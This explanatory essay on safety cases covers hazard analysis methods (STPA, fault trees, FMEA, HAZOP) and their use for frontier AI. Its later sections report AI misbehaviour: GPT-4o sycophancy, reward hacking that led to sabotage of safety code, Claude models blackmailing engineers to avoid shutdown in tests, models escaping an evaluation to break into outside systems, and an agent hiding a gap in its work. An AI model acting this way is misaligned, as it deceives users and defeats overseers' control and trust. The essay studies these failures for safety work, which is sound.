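> We know of three ways in which a patient using this pump can develop dangerously low blood sugar. If the pump over-delivers, the limiter stops it about 99% of the time, whether the batteries are full or low. If someone enters the wrong prescription, a second person catches the error about half the time. If a patient skips a meal, nothing in the pump protects them. We found no other way in a month of simulated use, but we think that test would have missed a serious one about half the time.

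The pump is now safer, although the document makes it sound more dangerous. On the earlier figures, the prescription check reduces expected episodes from 40.6 a year to 28.1. The makers can estimate only 13.1 of these, from over-delivery and wrong prescriptions. The other 15 come from skipped meals and any causes still unlisted.

Someone deciding whether to approve the pump for home use would learn little from the first version except that the limiter is good. After reading the second, they might ask for a sensor that stops delivery whenever blood sugar drops, whatever the reason.

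### How many defeaters are enough

Building confidence by removing doubts is called eliminative argumentation. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein set it out in a 2015 report for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. On this view, another thousand bench trials of the limiter should add little confidence, because they would add supporting evidence without eliminating any new defeater.

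Goodenough and his colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. The pump's makers have eliminated two out of five, or 40%. This figure is useful for tracking progress but should not be read as a probability. If the makers added ten trivial defeaters and eliminated them all, the figure would rise to 12 out of 15, or 80%, without any patient being safer. Like the hazard log, the count also includes only what somebody has thought of.

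Rushby sets a stricter standard, indefeasibility. An argument meets it when its authors have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their conclusion. He shows why it is needed with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A safety case can be right in the same way if its authors reason badly about a system that happens to be safe. To meet Rushby's standard, Alice would have had to consider that the clock might be broken, and check.

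Rushby concedes that, in practice, the test for indefeasibility is whether anyone can *imagine* new evidence that would change their mind. The test therefore depends on the imagination of the people involved, which can be limited, as it was for the car mechanics who overlooked missing branches of a fault tree. Authors can aim for indefeasibility, but they have no reliable way of knowing when they have achieved it. Rushby does not see how to measure how rigorously a team has searched for defeaters.

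He also thinks the standard is credible only for systems whose behaviour and surroundings are highly predictable. Aircraft makers work hard to meet this condition. A single adaptive program could control an aircraft from take-off to cruise, but regulators consider such programs too unpredictable, so an aircraft may instead switch between as many as 30 separately certified programs. AI developers have no comparable way to make their models predictable.

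Rushby and Robin Bloomfield later developed these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0. Authors look for defeaters as they write and keep a record of the ones they refute. They list any remaining doubts as residual risks, and someone has to judge whether those are acceptable. This makes the standard more practical, because a team can admit a doubt without abandoning the whole argument.

### Why a confidence score can mislead

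Some researchers want to replace this kind of judgement with a number. They assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combine the figures with a formula to get a result such as "90% confident that the system is safe". Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods, tried to make each produce an absurd result, and succeeded with nine. Two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable for the test.

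One method's inventors worked through an example in which they were 85% confident that the hazard analysis was complete, and the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the completeness figure in that example.

| Confidence that the hazard analysis is complete | Resulting confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
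| 0.1% | 86.4% |

Under this method, someone almost certain that the analysis had missed hazards would still calculate 86% confidence in the system. The result hardly depends on whether the analysis found all the hazards, even though that is the premise a safety argument depends on most.

Another method scored an argument covering 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway supposed that the evidence about one of them was very bad, and the support for the overall safety claim still came to 0.77 out of 1. When they then merged 19 of the other hazards into a single entry, the score fell to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. A third method rated confidence in a hazard log using criteria that included whether its checker was independent of its author and whether there was information about the team's competence. A log written by one engineer and checked by another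 could therefore score very high even if both had a long and well-documented history of incompetence.

Averaging confidence across hazards is one way a safety argument can obscure a weak point. Suppose a team is 99% sure it has controlled each of 20 hazards and only 5% sure it has controlled another. Its average confidence is about 95%. But the system is safe only if the team has controlled *all* the hazards, and the chance of that is about 4% if the hazards are independent.

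A method's inventors have to show that it can be trusted, and in 2016 none had strong evidence of that. A few absurd results cannot show how a method performs on typical safety cases, and Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong or that no method could work. A reviewer who receives a confidence score can repeat the test in a few minutes by asking the safety case's authors to set their confidence in the hazard list close to zero. If the overall score barely changes, the score should play no part in the decision.

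Numbers are more useful for comparing pieces of evidence. Rushby suggests asking how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For the claim that the pump has no serious unlisted path, the bench trials have a ratio of 1, so they are no evidence either way. The nurses' uneventful month was twice as likely if there was no such path as if there was one, so its ratio of 2 gives the claim modest support.

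## Finding hazards with STPA and how it compares with older methods

A team that claims to have listed every hazard should be able to explain how it searched. One search method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Analysts map who or what gives commands in a system, then work through the ways each command could cause harm. They hope to find causes of harm that involve no broken part, which older methods can miss. The evidence that they succeed is encouraging, but much of it comes from people who developed or teach STPA.

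### Accidents without a broken part

Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of events. In an example from the *STPA Handbook*, moisture gets into a steel tank, rust weakens the metal, the tank bursts under pressure and fragments hit someone. An engineer can break that chain at any link, perhaps by coating the steel or keeping people away from the tank.

The chain is less helpful when every part does what its designers specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander most likely crashed in 1999 because its legs unfolded during the descent, as planned, and shook the touchdown sensors. The sensors signalled a landing, and the software shut down the engines, as it was supposed to do on landing, while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. The handbook has a milder example from Washington State, where a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with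 its engine off. The local ferries moved the cars while their engines were off, so the device disabled them as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks had cleared the decks.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats both events as inadequate control. A controller is a person, team or program that gives commands to a controlled process and receives information back, called feedback. It also has a process model, which is its current understanding of the situation. The process model in the lander's software included a stored value for whether the spacecraft had landed, and that value was wrong. A broken sensor could have caused the same crash, so STAMP still covers broken parts, but as one of several reasons a controller might give a harmful command.

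### Three steps at a school bus

Suppose a driverless car has stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights. Its driving software can ask a remote worker for help, and a fleet operator manages the cars and the workers. The company is invented, but its arrangements resemble Waymo's.

Analysts first agree on losses and hazards. Here the losses are that someone dies or is injured (L-1) and that the company loses its permission to operate (L-2). Two hazards can lead to them:

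- H-1: The car passes a school bus while the bus is signalling traffic to stop. [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: The car blocks a road that others need, such as an ambulance crew. [L-1, L-2]

Without H-2, a car that never moved again would count as safe. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level. "The camera misses the flashing lights" is a cause of H-1, so it does not belong among them.

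The team then turns each hazard into a constraint. The car must not pass the bus while the signals are on. If it starts to pass anyway, it must stop before it reaches anyone who might be crossing. Neither constraint names a safeguard, because a team that picks one now may overlook a better one.

The second step is to draw the control structure. In the usual diagram, downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. The same information fits in a table.

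| Controller | Commands | What the commands act on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet operator | Release software, set working rules, suspend service | Driving software and remote workers | Logs, incident reports, complaints |
| Remote worker | Answer questions, for example "the signals are off" | Driving software | Camera images and the wording of the question |
| Driving software | Drive on, stay stopped | Motors, brakes and steering | Sensors and the remote worker's answer |

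Simply drawing the structure can expose a flaw. In this one, the remote worker gets no feedback on what the car did after an answer, so a worker who often misreads school buses may never find out.

It also takes judgement. An analyst could argue that the worker only gives information, since the software still does the driving, and draw the worker's answer as a sideways arrow. The answer would then get no row in the next table. The analyst might still identify it later as bad information that led the software to drive on, but would have to think of it without the table's help.

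In the third step, analysts consider four ways each command could lead to a hazard: a controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Each hazardous case is called an unsafe control action. This table covers one command from each controller.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
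|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software: drive on | The car stays put after the bus has left (H-2) | The car drives on while the signals are on (H-1) | The car sets off just before the signals go off (H-1) | The car stops halfway past the bus and blocks the road (H-2) |
| Remote worker: "the signals are off" | The worker does not answer after the signals go off, so the car waits (H-2) | **The worker says the signals are off when they are on (H-1)** | The answer was right when the worker sent it, but arrives after the signals come on (H-1) | Does not apply to a single answer |
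| Fleet operator: suspend driving near schools | The operator keeps cars running after several have passed buses (H-1) | The operator halts cars in the middle of trips, and they block roads (H-2) | The operator waits weeks for a full diagnosis before suspending (H-1) | The operator resumes before checking that the fix covers the known causes (H-1) |

The entry in bold resembles what happened in Austin in January 2026, when a remote worker wrongly answered "No" to a Waymo car's prompt about a bus's signals. An analyst can find it almost mechanically by taking a command from the diagram and asking when it would be harmful.

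Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that analysts at this stage do not consider whether a safeguard already exists. This helps protect against single-mitigation fixation, because a team that has just fixed the driving software still has to fill in the remote worker's row.

### Building the scenarios

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. The handbook divides these explanations, called loss scenarios, into reasons why a controller might give a harmful command and reasons why a good command might not be carried out properly. Practitioners complained that this step felt ad hoc compared with the third. In response, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, set out a formal version with four classes of scenario, one for each part of the control loop. Applied to the remote worker's wrong answer, they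 look like this:

| Class | Scenario | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The images show that the signals are on, but the worker says they are off | Three drivers have just passed the bus, so the worker assumes it has finished loading |
| 2. Feedback | The signals are on, but the images do not show it | A still image caught the lamps between flashes |
| 3. Path of the command | The worker does not say that the signals are off, but the software receives that answer | The software matches another car's answer to this car's question |
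| 4. Controlled process | The software does not receive that answer, but the car drives on as if it had | A rule about clearing the way for priority vehicles takes over |

The last reason resembles the fault behind Waymo's 2025 recall. Analysts who started with the remote worker could therefore have found a quite different path to the same hazard.

The four classes cover every scenario. Suppose the signals are on and the car drives past as if a worker had said they were off. If the software did not receive that answer, the scenario is in class 4. If the software received it but the worker did not send it, the scenario is in class 3. When the worker did send it, the scenario is in class 1 if the images showed the signals correctly and class 2 if they did not. The same reasoning works for the other types of unsafe control action, with suitable changes of wording. Analysts may still fail to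 think of some of the reasons that belong in each class.

Thomas uses the Mars lander to demonstrate a good technique for finding those reasons. The analyst assumes that the sensors signal a touchdown while the spacecraft is in the air and that nothing is broken. A working sensor signals a touchdown when vibration exceeds some threshold, so the analyst can ask the engineers what might shake the legs in mid-air. They would probably mention the unfolding legs or the parachute. That question is much easier to answer than "what could go wrong with the landing?" The equivalent question about the bus is how a working camera could show dark lamps when the signals are on.

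Different reasons call for different safeguards. Sending the worker a few seconds of video would show that the lamps are flashing, but it wouldn't help if the worker assumes the bus has finished loading. A rule that the car never passes an extended stop arm, whatever answer it receives, would help with all four classes. But the rule only works if the car can detect that the arm is extended, and the car may have asked for help because it couldn't.

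This does not prove that STPA would have prevented the Austin incident. The example takes its controllers and commands from an event whose outcome was already known, which makes it easy to include a row for the remote worker. An analyst working two years earlier might have left the worker out, or filled in that cell along with hundreds of others and judged the hazard too unlikely to pursue. Thomas's lander example has the same weakness.

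### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

A fault tree, like the one for a car that won't start, works down from an unwanted event to its causes. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur together. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for Finland's nuclear safety research programme, gives the example of a water supply with two pumps, either of which is enough. Each pump can fail in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 minimal combinations that stop the water. If each cause has a one in 1,000 chance and the failures are independent, a pump fails about four times in 1,000, and both fail about 16 times in a million. Fault trees can include human errors, such as "the worker gives a wrong answer" under "the car passes the bus", but only if the analyst thinks of them.

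Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, from the parts up. Analysts list each component, the ways it can fail and what would happen next. Many teams also score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to rank them. For the driverless car, they would list a dirty lens, a dropped radio link and a sticking brake. This is a thorough way to find single failures with serious effects. It is less suited to cases where a worker looks carefully at a misleading picture and gives an honest but wrong answer, because no component has failed. Some teams apply FMEA to work procedures, listing human tasks instead of components, and their list could easily include a wrong answer.

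In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for deviations from what the designers intended. Chemical engineers developed the method for process plants. The team takes one section of the plant at a time and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. For "reverse flow" in a pipe, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. Applying "reverse" to the remote worker's answer would produce the same entry as in the STPA table.

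All three older methods can therefore identify the remote worker's mistake, but they differ from STPA in how likely an analyst is to consider the worker. A HAZOP team working from a drawing of pipes, or an FMEA team working from a parts list, may have nothing that shows the worker. STPA analysts have to draw the people who give commands before starting the table, although they can still leave someone out.

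### What the comparison studies found

Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios those methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Published comparisons support part of this claim.

In 2013, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which is funded largely by power companies, published a study of methods for analysing digital controls in nuclear plants, including fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA. By Leveson's account, specialists in each method analysed a real plant design without knowing about an accident that had already happened with it, and only the STPA analysis included the path that led to the accident. This is the right kind of test because the specialists couldn't work backwards from the accident. But the test covered only one accident, and one team's skill or luck could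 explain the result.

EPRI concluded that no single method was good enough for digital systems. It later worked with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, on HAZCADS, a procedure that combines STPA with fault trees. EPRI (2022) called STPA "an efficient and proven method" in slides that cited its own workshops and experiments. EPRI did not invent STPA, so its decision to keep using the method is more persuasive than praise from the developers. However, combining STPA with fault trees suggests that STPA was not sufficient on its own.

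In a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart, published in 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, a statistically significant difference. They did not find STPA significantly harder or easier to understand or use than the other methods, but it took them longer. At least for beginners, that is at odds with the claim that STPA is much cheaper. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner were not neutral, because they have also built software for STPA. They also counted requirements without testing how many would have prevented an accident.

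A 2019 study by Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and three colleagues was less favourable to STPA. They compared an FMEA and an STPA of the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. FMEA identified more hazards involving failed components, while STPA identified more involving software. The case study covered only one system, and differences between the analysts could account for some of the pattern. Still, it is a counterexample to the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find, and a reason to keep using FMEA.

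Thomas lists 14 applications of his formal scenario method in aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and software, and reports that analysts found overlooked scenarios in every one. In one case, he says, the analysts caught catastrophic flaws in an aircraft's controls after regulators had certified the aircraft but before it went into operation. At least 11 of the 14 were MIT theses or had authors from MIT, but the larger problem is that most of these projects seem to have had no control group. A second team that spends months on a system will usually find something the first team missed, whatever method it uses. To show that STPA made the difference, a researcher would have to give another team the same amount of time and a different method.

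In a fair 2014 assessment, Teikari, who was not one of STPA's developers, wrote that in some systems STPA had revealed faults that traditional methods missed. He said experience with it had been very positive, but he wanted more of it to come from independent users. That request still seems reasonable more than a decade later.

Researchers have given less attention to whether different analysts get the same answer. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics* (2022), Adam Hulme and colleagues checked how closely people using STPA and two other systems-based methods agreed with their own earlier analyses and with experts' analyses. People using STPA identified the most risks, but agreement was only weak to moderate for all three methods. This does not directly show how closely separate STPA teams would agree, but people who do not reproduce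 their own results are unlikely to match each other closely.

FMEA has a similar problem. In 2009, Nada Shebl and two colleagues reported on two hospital teams that had separately analysed how the same hospital trust used two antibiotics. Only 17% of the failures they identified appeared on both lists. A single team's list is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing, even when the team follows the method properly.

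### What STPA has added for frontier AI

Three studies have applied STPA to the most capable AI models. Their main contribution is to include the people and organisations around the model, which tests of the model alone leave out.

Mylius analysed a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The main hazard he examined was that the agent might send the company's confidential data to outsiders. He found several ways this could happen that had little to do with the agent's abilities:

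- The security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown, because the company wants to finish an important project.
- Security staff want to act, but lack the authority to overrule the heads of research.
- A human reviewer finds the agent persuasive and approves work that the reviewer would otherwise have considered suspicious.
- A technical safeguard fails because of a software bug, and nobody knows because nothing checks that it worked.

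A test of how often the company's monitors detect an attempted leak would not reveal the first two paths, because the monitors work in both. Mylius notes that the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so these additions are not evidence of a poor search. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. He also worked from a published description, not a real company's system.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent that works on its developer's own software. The STPA analysis has three controllers, which are the company's safety and security staff, its software engineers, and the agent itself. One hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. Under that hazard, the paper lists a scenario in which everybody does the right thing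 but the agent still causes harm because the command to stop it comes too late. The command is late either because the company's procedure for deciding is slow or because the warning waits in a queue.

The second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in a system's description, since analysts may not be able to inspect the system itself. Carlucci and colleagues applied it mainly to AI companies' published safety frameworks and to regulations, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the documents named someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. Four activities had no named owner, including assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. The companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, so the gaps are in what outsiders can verify. Asking who is responsible for each activity takes a safety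 case reviewer little effort and has a clear answer.

The third is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), from Erik Hollnagel, one of the researchers who studied accident investigators' manuals. It deals with ordinary variation in how people work, and how small changes can add up when nothing has failed. Using it, Carlucci and colleagues described four patterns:

- Several safeguards loosen together over months, because the same pressure to work faster affects all of them.
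- The company upgrades the model overnight, but its safeguards are still tuned to the old one.
- The agent writes so much of the code and tests that its own habits become the standard for judging its work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation first and then see what they expect to see in the code.

The first pattern undermines any safety case that multiplies the failure rates of separate safeguards, for the same reason as in the four accidents. The second pattern could make a safety case outdated within a day, even if every test in it was sound.

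Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they could not say whether any of these patterns was happening. They rejected fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP on theoretical grounds without trying them, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event for a fault tree to start from. They also reported dropping two of their own candidate patterns, which is reassuring because it suggests they checked the method's results. One pattern was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

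The remaining study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), is more of a reference list than an analysis of one system. It sorts the causes of lost control by the part of the control loop they affect. An analyst can use these causes as prompts in the fourth step of STPA. One entry covers a controller that lacks the right safety rules because AI has developed faster than regulation. Another covers an AI system that has goals its designers did not intend and complies with commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. Barrett and colleagues also expect mistakes in timing and duration to be especially hard to deal with, because an AI system can act much faster than the people supervising it.

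Their list covers one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI model. It leaves out AI systems that control other systems, groups of interacting AI agents, and people who deliberately undermine the controls. The researchers say it is an open question whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than today's. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, trying to draw one might at least help its designers realise they should not build it.

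These studies show that STPA can generate plausible hazards for AI companies to check, but not how many of the hazards are real or whether an experienced safety team would have found the same ones in the same time without a formal method. The studies are also not fully independent, because Sean Fillingham worked on both later studies, Mylius advised the researchers on both, and Thomas reviewed Mylius's paper. The next useful step would be for an AI company to try STPA on a system it runs. Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two people would compare their results with the company's existing list of hazards and record how long the work took.

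### Labour, skill and what STPA cannot measure

The amount of work grows quickly with the number of commands. The school-bus table has three commands and 11 entries, and each entry has four classes of scenario, which makes 44 scenarios to explain. Mylius's analysis has at least 24 commands, judging by its numbering, which could mean up to 384 scenarios, each with several possible reasons. Analysts can start with the hazards that matter most, but a busy team may never get to the rest.

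The effort required can still be reasonable. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They identified defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight, and Thomas co-wrote the report on the pilot, but preventing even one incident might have justified the work.

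AI models can do some of the drafting. A model can fill 384 rows in minutes, but a person still has to read them. Carlucci and colleagues had one instance of a language model propose loss scenarios and another sort them into groups. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

STPA's results also depend on the analyst. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024), a shorter tutorial, Thomas says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. In their view, STPA still relies on these judgements but lets others inspect them. A reviewer should therefore start with the control structure, because anyone missing from it will also be missing from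 every table that follows.

STPA does not produce probabilities. In the formula for residual risk, it can usefully move a path from *u*, the unlisted paths, to the list, but it does not estimate how often that path causes harm or how much a safeguard would help. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because the public record contains no data on how often such events happen. A safety case that has to show a rate must get it from another source, such as operating records or a fault tree. There may be no good source yet for an AI model's behaviour.

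STPA cannot guarantee a complete list of scenarios. Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can. Thomas's four classes cover every scenario for a given command, but only if the command is in the diagram. The school-bus example has an entry in every cell that applies, but it leaves out the bus driver, who controls the signals. A driver who waves the car through while the lights are flashing, or folds the stop arm before the last child has crossed, could cause an injury that none of the 44 scenarios describes.

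## Alignment fixes and AI safety cases that cover only the tested failure

When an AI company finds that a model misbehaves, it usually changes the model's alignment training, which is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend, and then tests the model again. An engineer can take a dose limiter apart to see how it works, but developers can only partly work out what a model has learned, so they judge a fix mostly by how the model behaves in tests. A model that stops blackmailing people in a test may have learned not to blackmail anyone, or it may have learned only how to act in situations that resemble the test, and its score would be the same in either case.

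The best-documented examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic because both have published accounts of their own mistakes. Companies that publish less may have made the same mistakes or worse ones.

### A release without a sycophancy test

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update was meant, among other things, to make better use of users' feedback, but it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI gave the model new instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

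OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came before the release.

| Check | Result before release |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | Nothing that blocked the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
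| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a test that a new model had to pass.

The trial with users could not fill the gap, because OpenAI's trials judge a new model by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added as a reward in training. OpenAI acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to flatter people would tend to do well in the trial.

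OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. At Waymo, a change to one part of the software similarly made an existing safeguard dangerous around school buses. Neither is a pure case of single-mitigation fixation. OpenAI wasn't testing its safeguard against sycophancy, and it overruled experts who had doubts because results on other subjects were good, but it had not fixed sycophancy and then declared the problem closed.

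Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which should catch the same failure if it recurs. It also promised to block releases over worrying behaviour even when the metrics look good. If kept, that promise will probably help more than the new tests in catching the next unexpected problem, because a tester can notice that a model seems wrong without having a test for the problem.

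### Safe in conversation, unsafe with tools

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what can happen when a model learns to do this. Anthropic's researchers taught a model about such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model cheated, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code for safety research.

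The researchers then gave the model safety training on chat-style conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked. The researchers had set up the cheating deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

Anthropic had found a similar gap in its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the safety data used to train the company's Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for conversation. But the Claude 4 models also worked as agents, and in tests with fictional dilemmas they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether another part of the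 training had taught the models to do this, and concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible.

The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing safety exercises, leaving each user's request unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour in the agent tests improved slightly but significantly faster than with the original exercises.

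### Training on the test

In Anthropic's first attempt to stop the blackmail, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the test, in which an AI system has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Kutasov and colleagues measured the results on three kinds of test scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

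| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Rate of misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to *users* who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% or less |

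The last two rows look equally good on these tests alone. Anthropic also ran automated audits, which it had kept separate from the training and which cover a wider range of behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. The advice data produced the best overall audit result, using less than a twentieth as much text.

Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies of a test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common in general. If a reviewer runs 20 of the test scenarios, a model that misbehaves in 22% of them has a 99% chance of doing so at least once. After training cuts the rate to 1%, that chance falls to 18%, even if the model is as likely as before to misbehave elsewhere. The training therefore makes the test less useful as a warning, whereas a bad limiter on an insulin pump would leave the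 patients' records intact as evidence.

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, but it shows that the problem occurred in a released model.

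Training directly on a known failure can still make sense. Kutasov and colleagues recommend it for narrow problems, such as one trick for getting a model to ignore its rules. But it is a mistake to take the improved score as evidence about a broader problem.

The advice data worked although it was quite unlike the tests. In the data, a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself has to decide what to do. This makes it harder to attribute the good score to familiarity with the tests. The quality of the data mattered as well as its breadth. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

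Other broad methods also carried over. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents persisted through further training with rewards. That is a large reduction, but the remaining rate is still high.

Even the best of these results warrant caution. The researchers tried many datasets and used the test scores to choose among them, so some of the best dataset's lead may be luck. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the methods work. They also point out that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the current tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour that those tests would miss.

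### Tests built from the last incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Zinner recounts in *What Would It Take to Restart?* (2026). OpenAI used what it learned to build a test of whether a model will go beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. In its September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that, with product safeguards turned off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

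Turning off those safeguards was a good choice because the test then measured the model's own behaviour. The result is strong evidence of improvement in situations like the one that led to the July break-in. It is weaker evidence about a model that exceeds its scope on an easy task because a shortcut is available, or because a malicious user has persuaded it to, and those causes would need their own tests.

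A fix can also look complete because the score covers only one kind of bad behaviour. For example, a clerk might ask a model to add up a year's invoices when the file for March is missing. If the model adds up the other 11 months without mentioning the gap, a test for improper actions would record a pass, because the model has not deleted a file or broken a rule. The clerk would then send the wrong total to the tax office. The omission also weakens human oversight, because people often rely on an agent's account of its work to decide whether that work needs checking.

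To find this fault, a developer would need a separate test that removes a file and checks whether the model mentions that the file is missing. A team that has trained a model to take fewer improper actions should therefore also check what the model reports about work it could not do.

### What an AI safety case can rest on

When an alignment fix fails outside its test, the failure matters most if a larger argument depends on the fix. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues published *Safety Cases*, an early proposal for how developers of advanced AI could argue that their systems would not cause a catastrophe. It sorts the arguments into four kinds. The third column of this table adds some ways each could fail.

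| Argument | Claim that carries the weight | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model is not capable of causing the harm | A new model or better tools make it capable, or the tests never drew out what it could do |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model even if it tried | The model finds a way around them, or nobody acts on an alarm |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but won't | Its good behaviour does not extend beyond the tests |
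| Deference | AI advisers that people have reason to trust judge the system safe | The advisers have the same faults as the system |

That October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* for using safety cases in both companies' self-regulation and government regulation. A safety case, they write, applies only "in a given operational context", and for AI that context can change quickly. A model that was safe enough as a chat assistant may not be once its owner connects it to a company's email and payment systems.

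Both papers were proposals, but companies now publish arguments of this kind about real models. A reviewer can ask which of the four claims the conclusion depends on. If it depends on the claim of inability, the reviewer can then ask what would protect people once a more capable model arrives.

### Anthropic's "low" rating and the next model

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as a trial run. They considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each reviewed the report.

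Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and gave METR an unredacted copy. By 3 March it had sent METR a revised version. METR (2026) reviewed both and included an appendix on the differences, so later readers can see how the argument changed during the outside review.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a longer risk report covering the period up to 15 July. The company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. Anthropic's most capable model by that date was available only inside the company, so the public could not test it.

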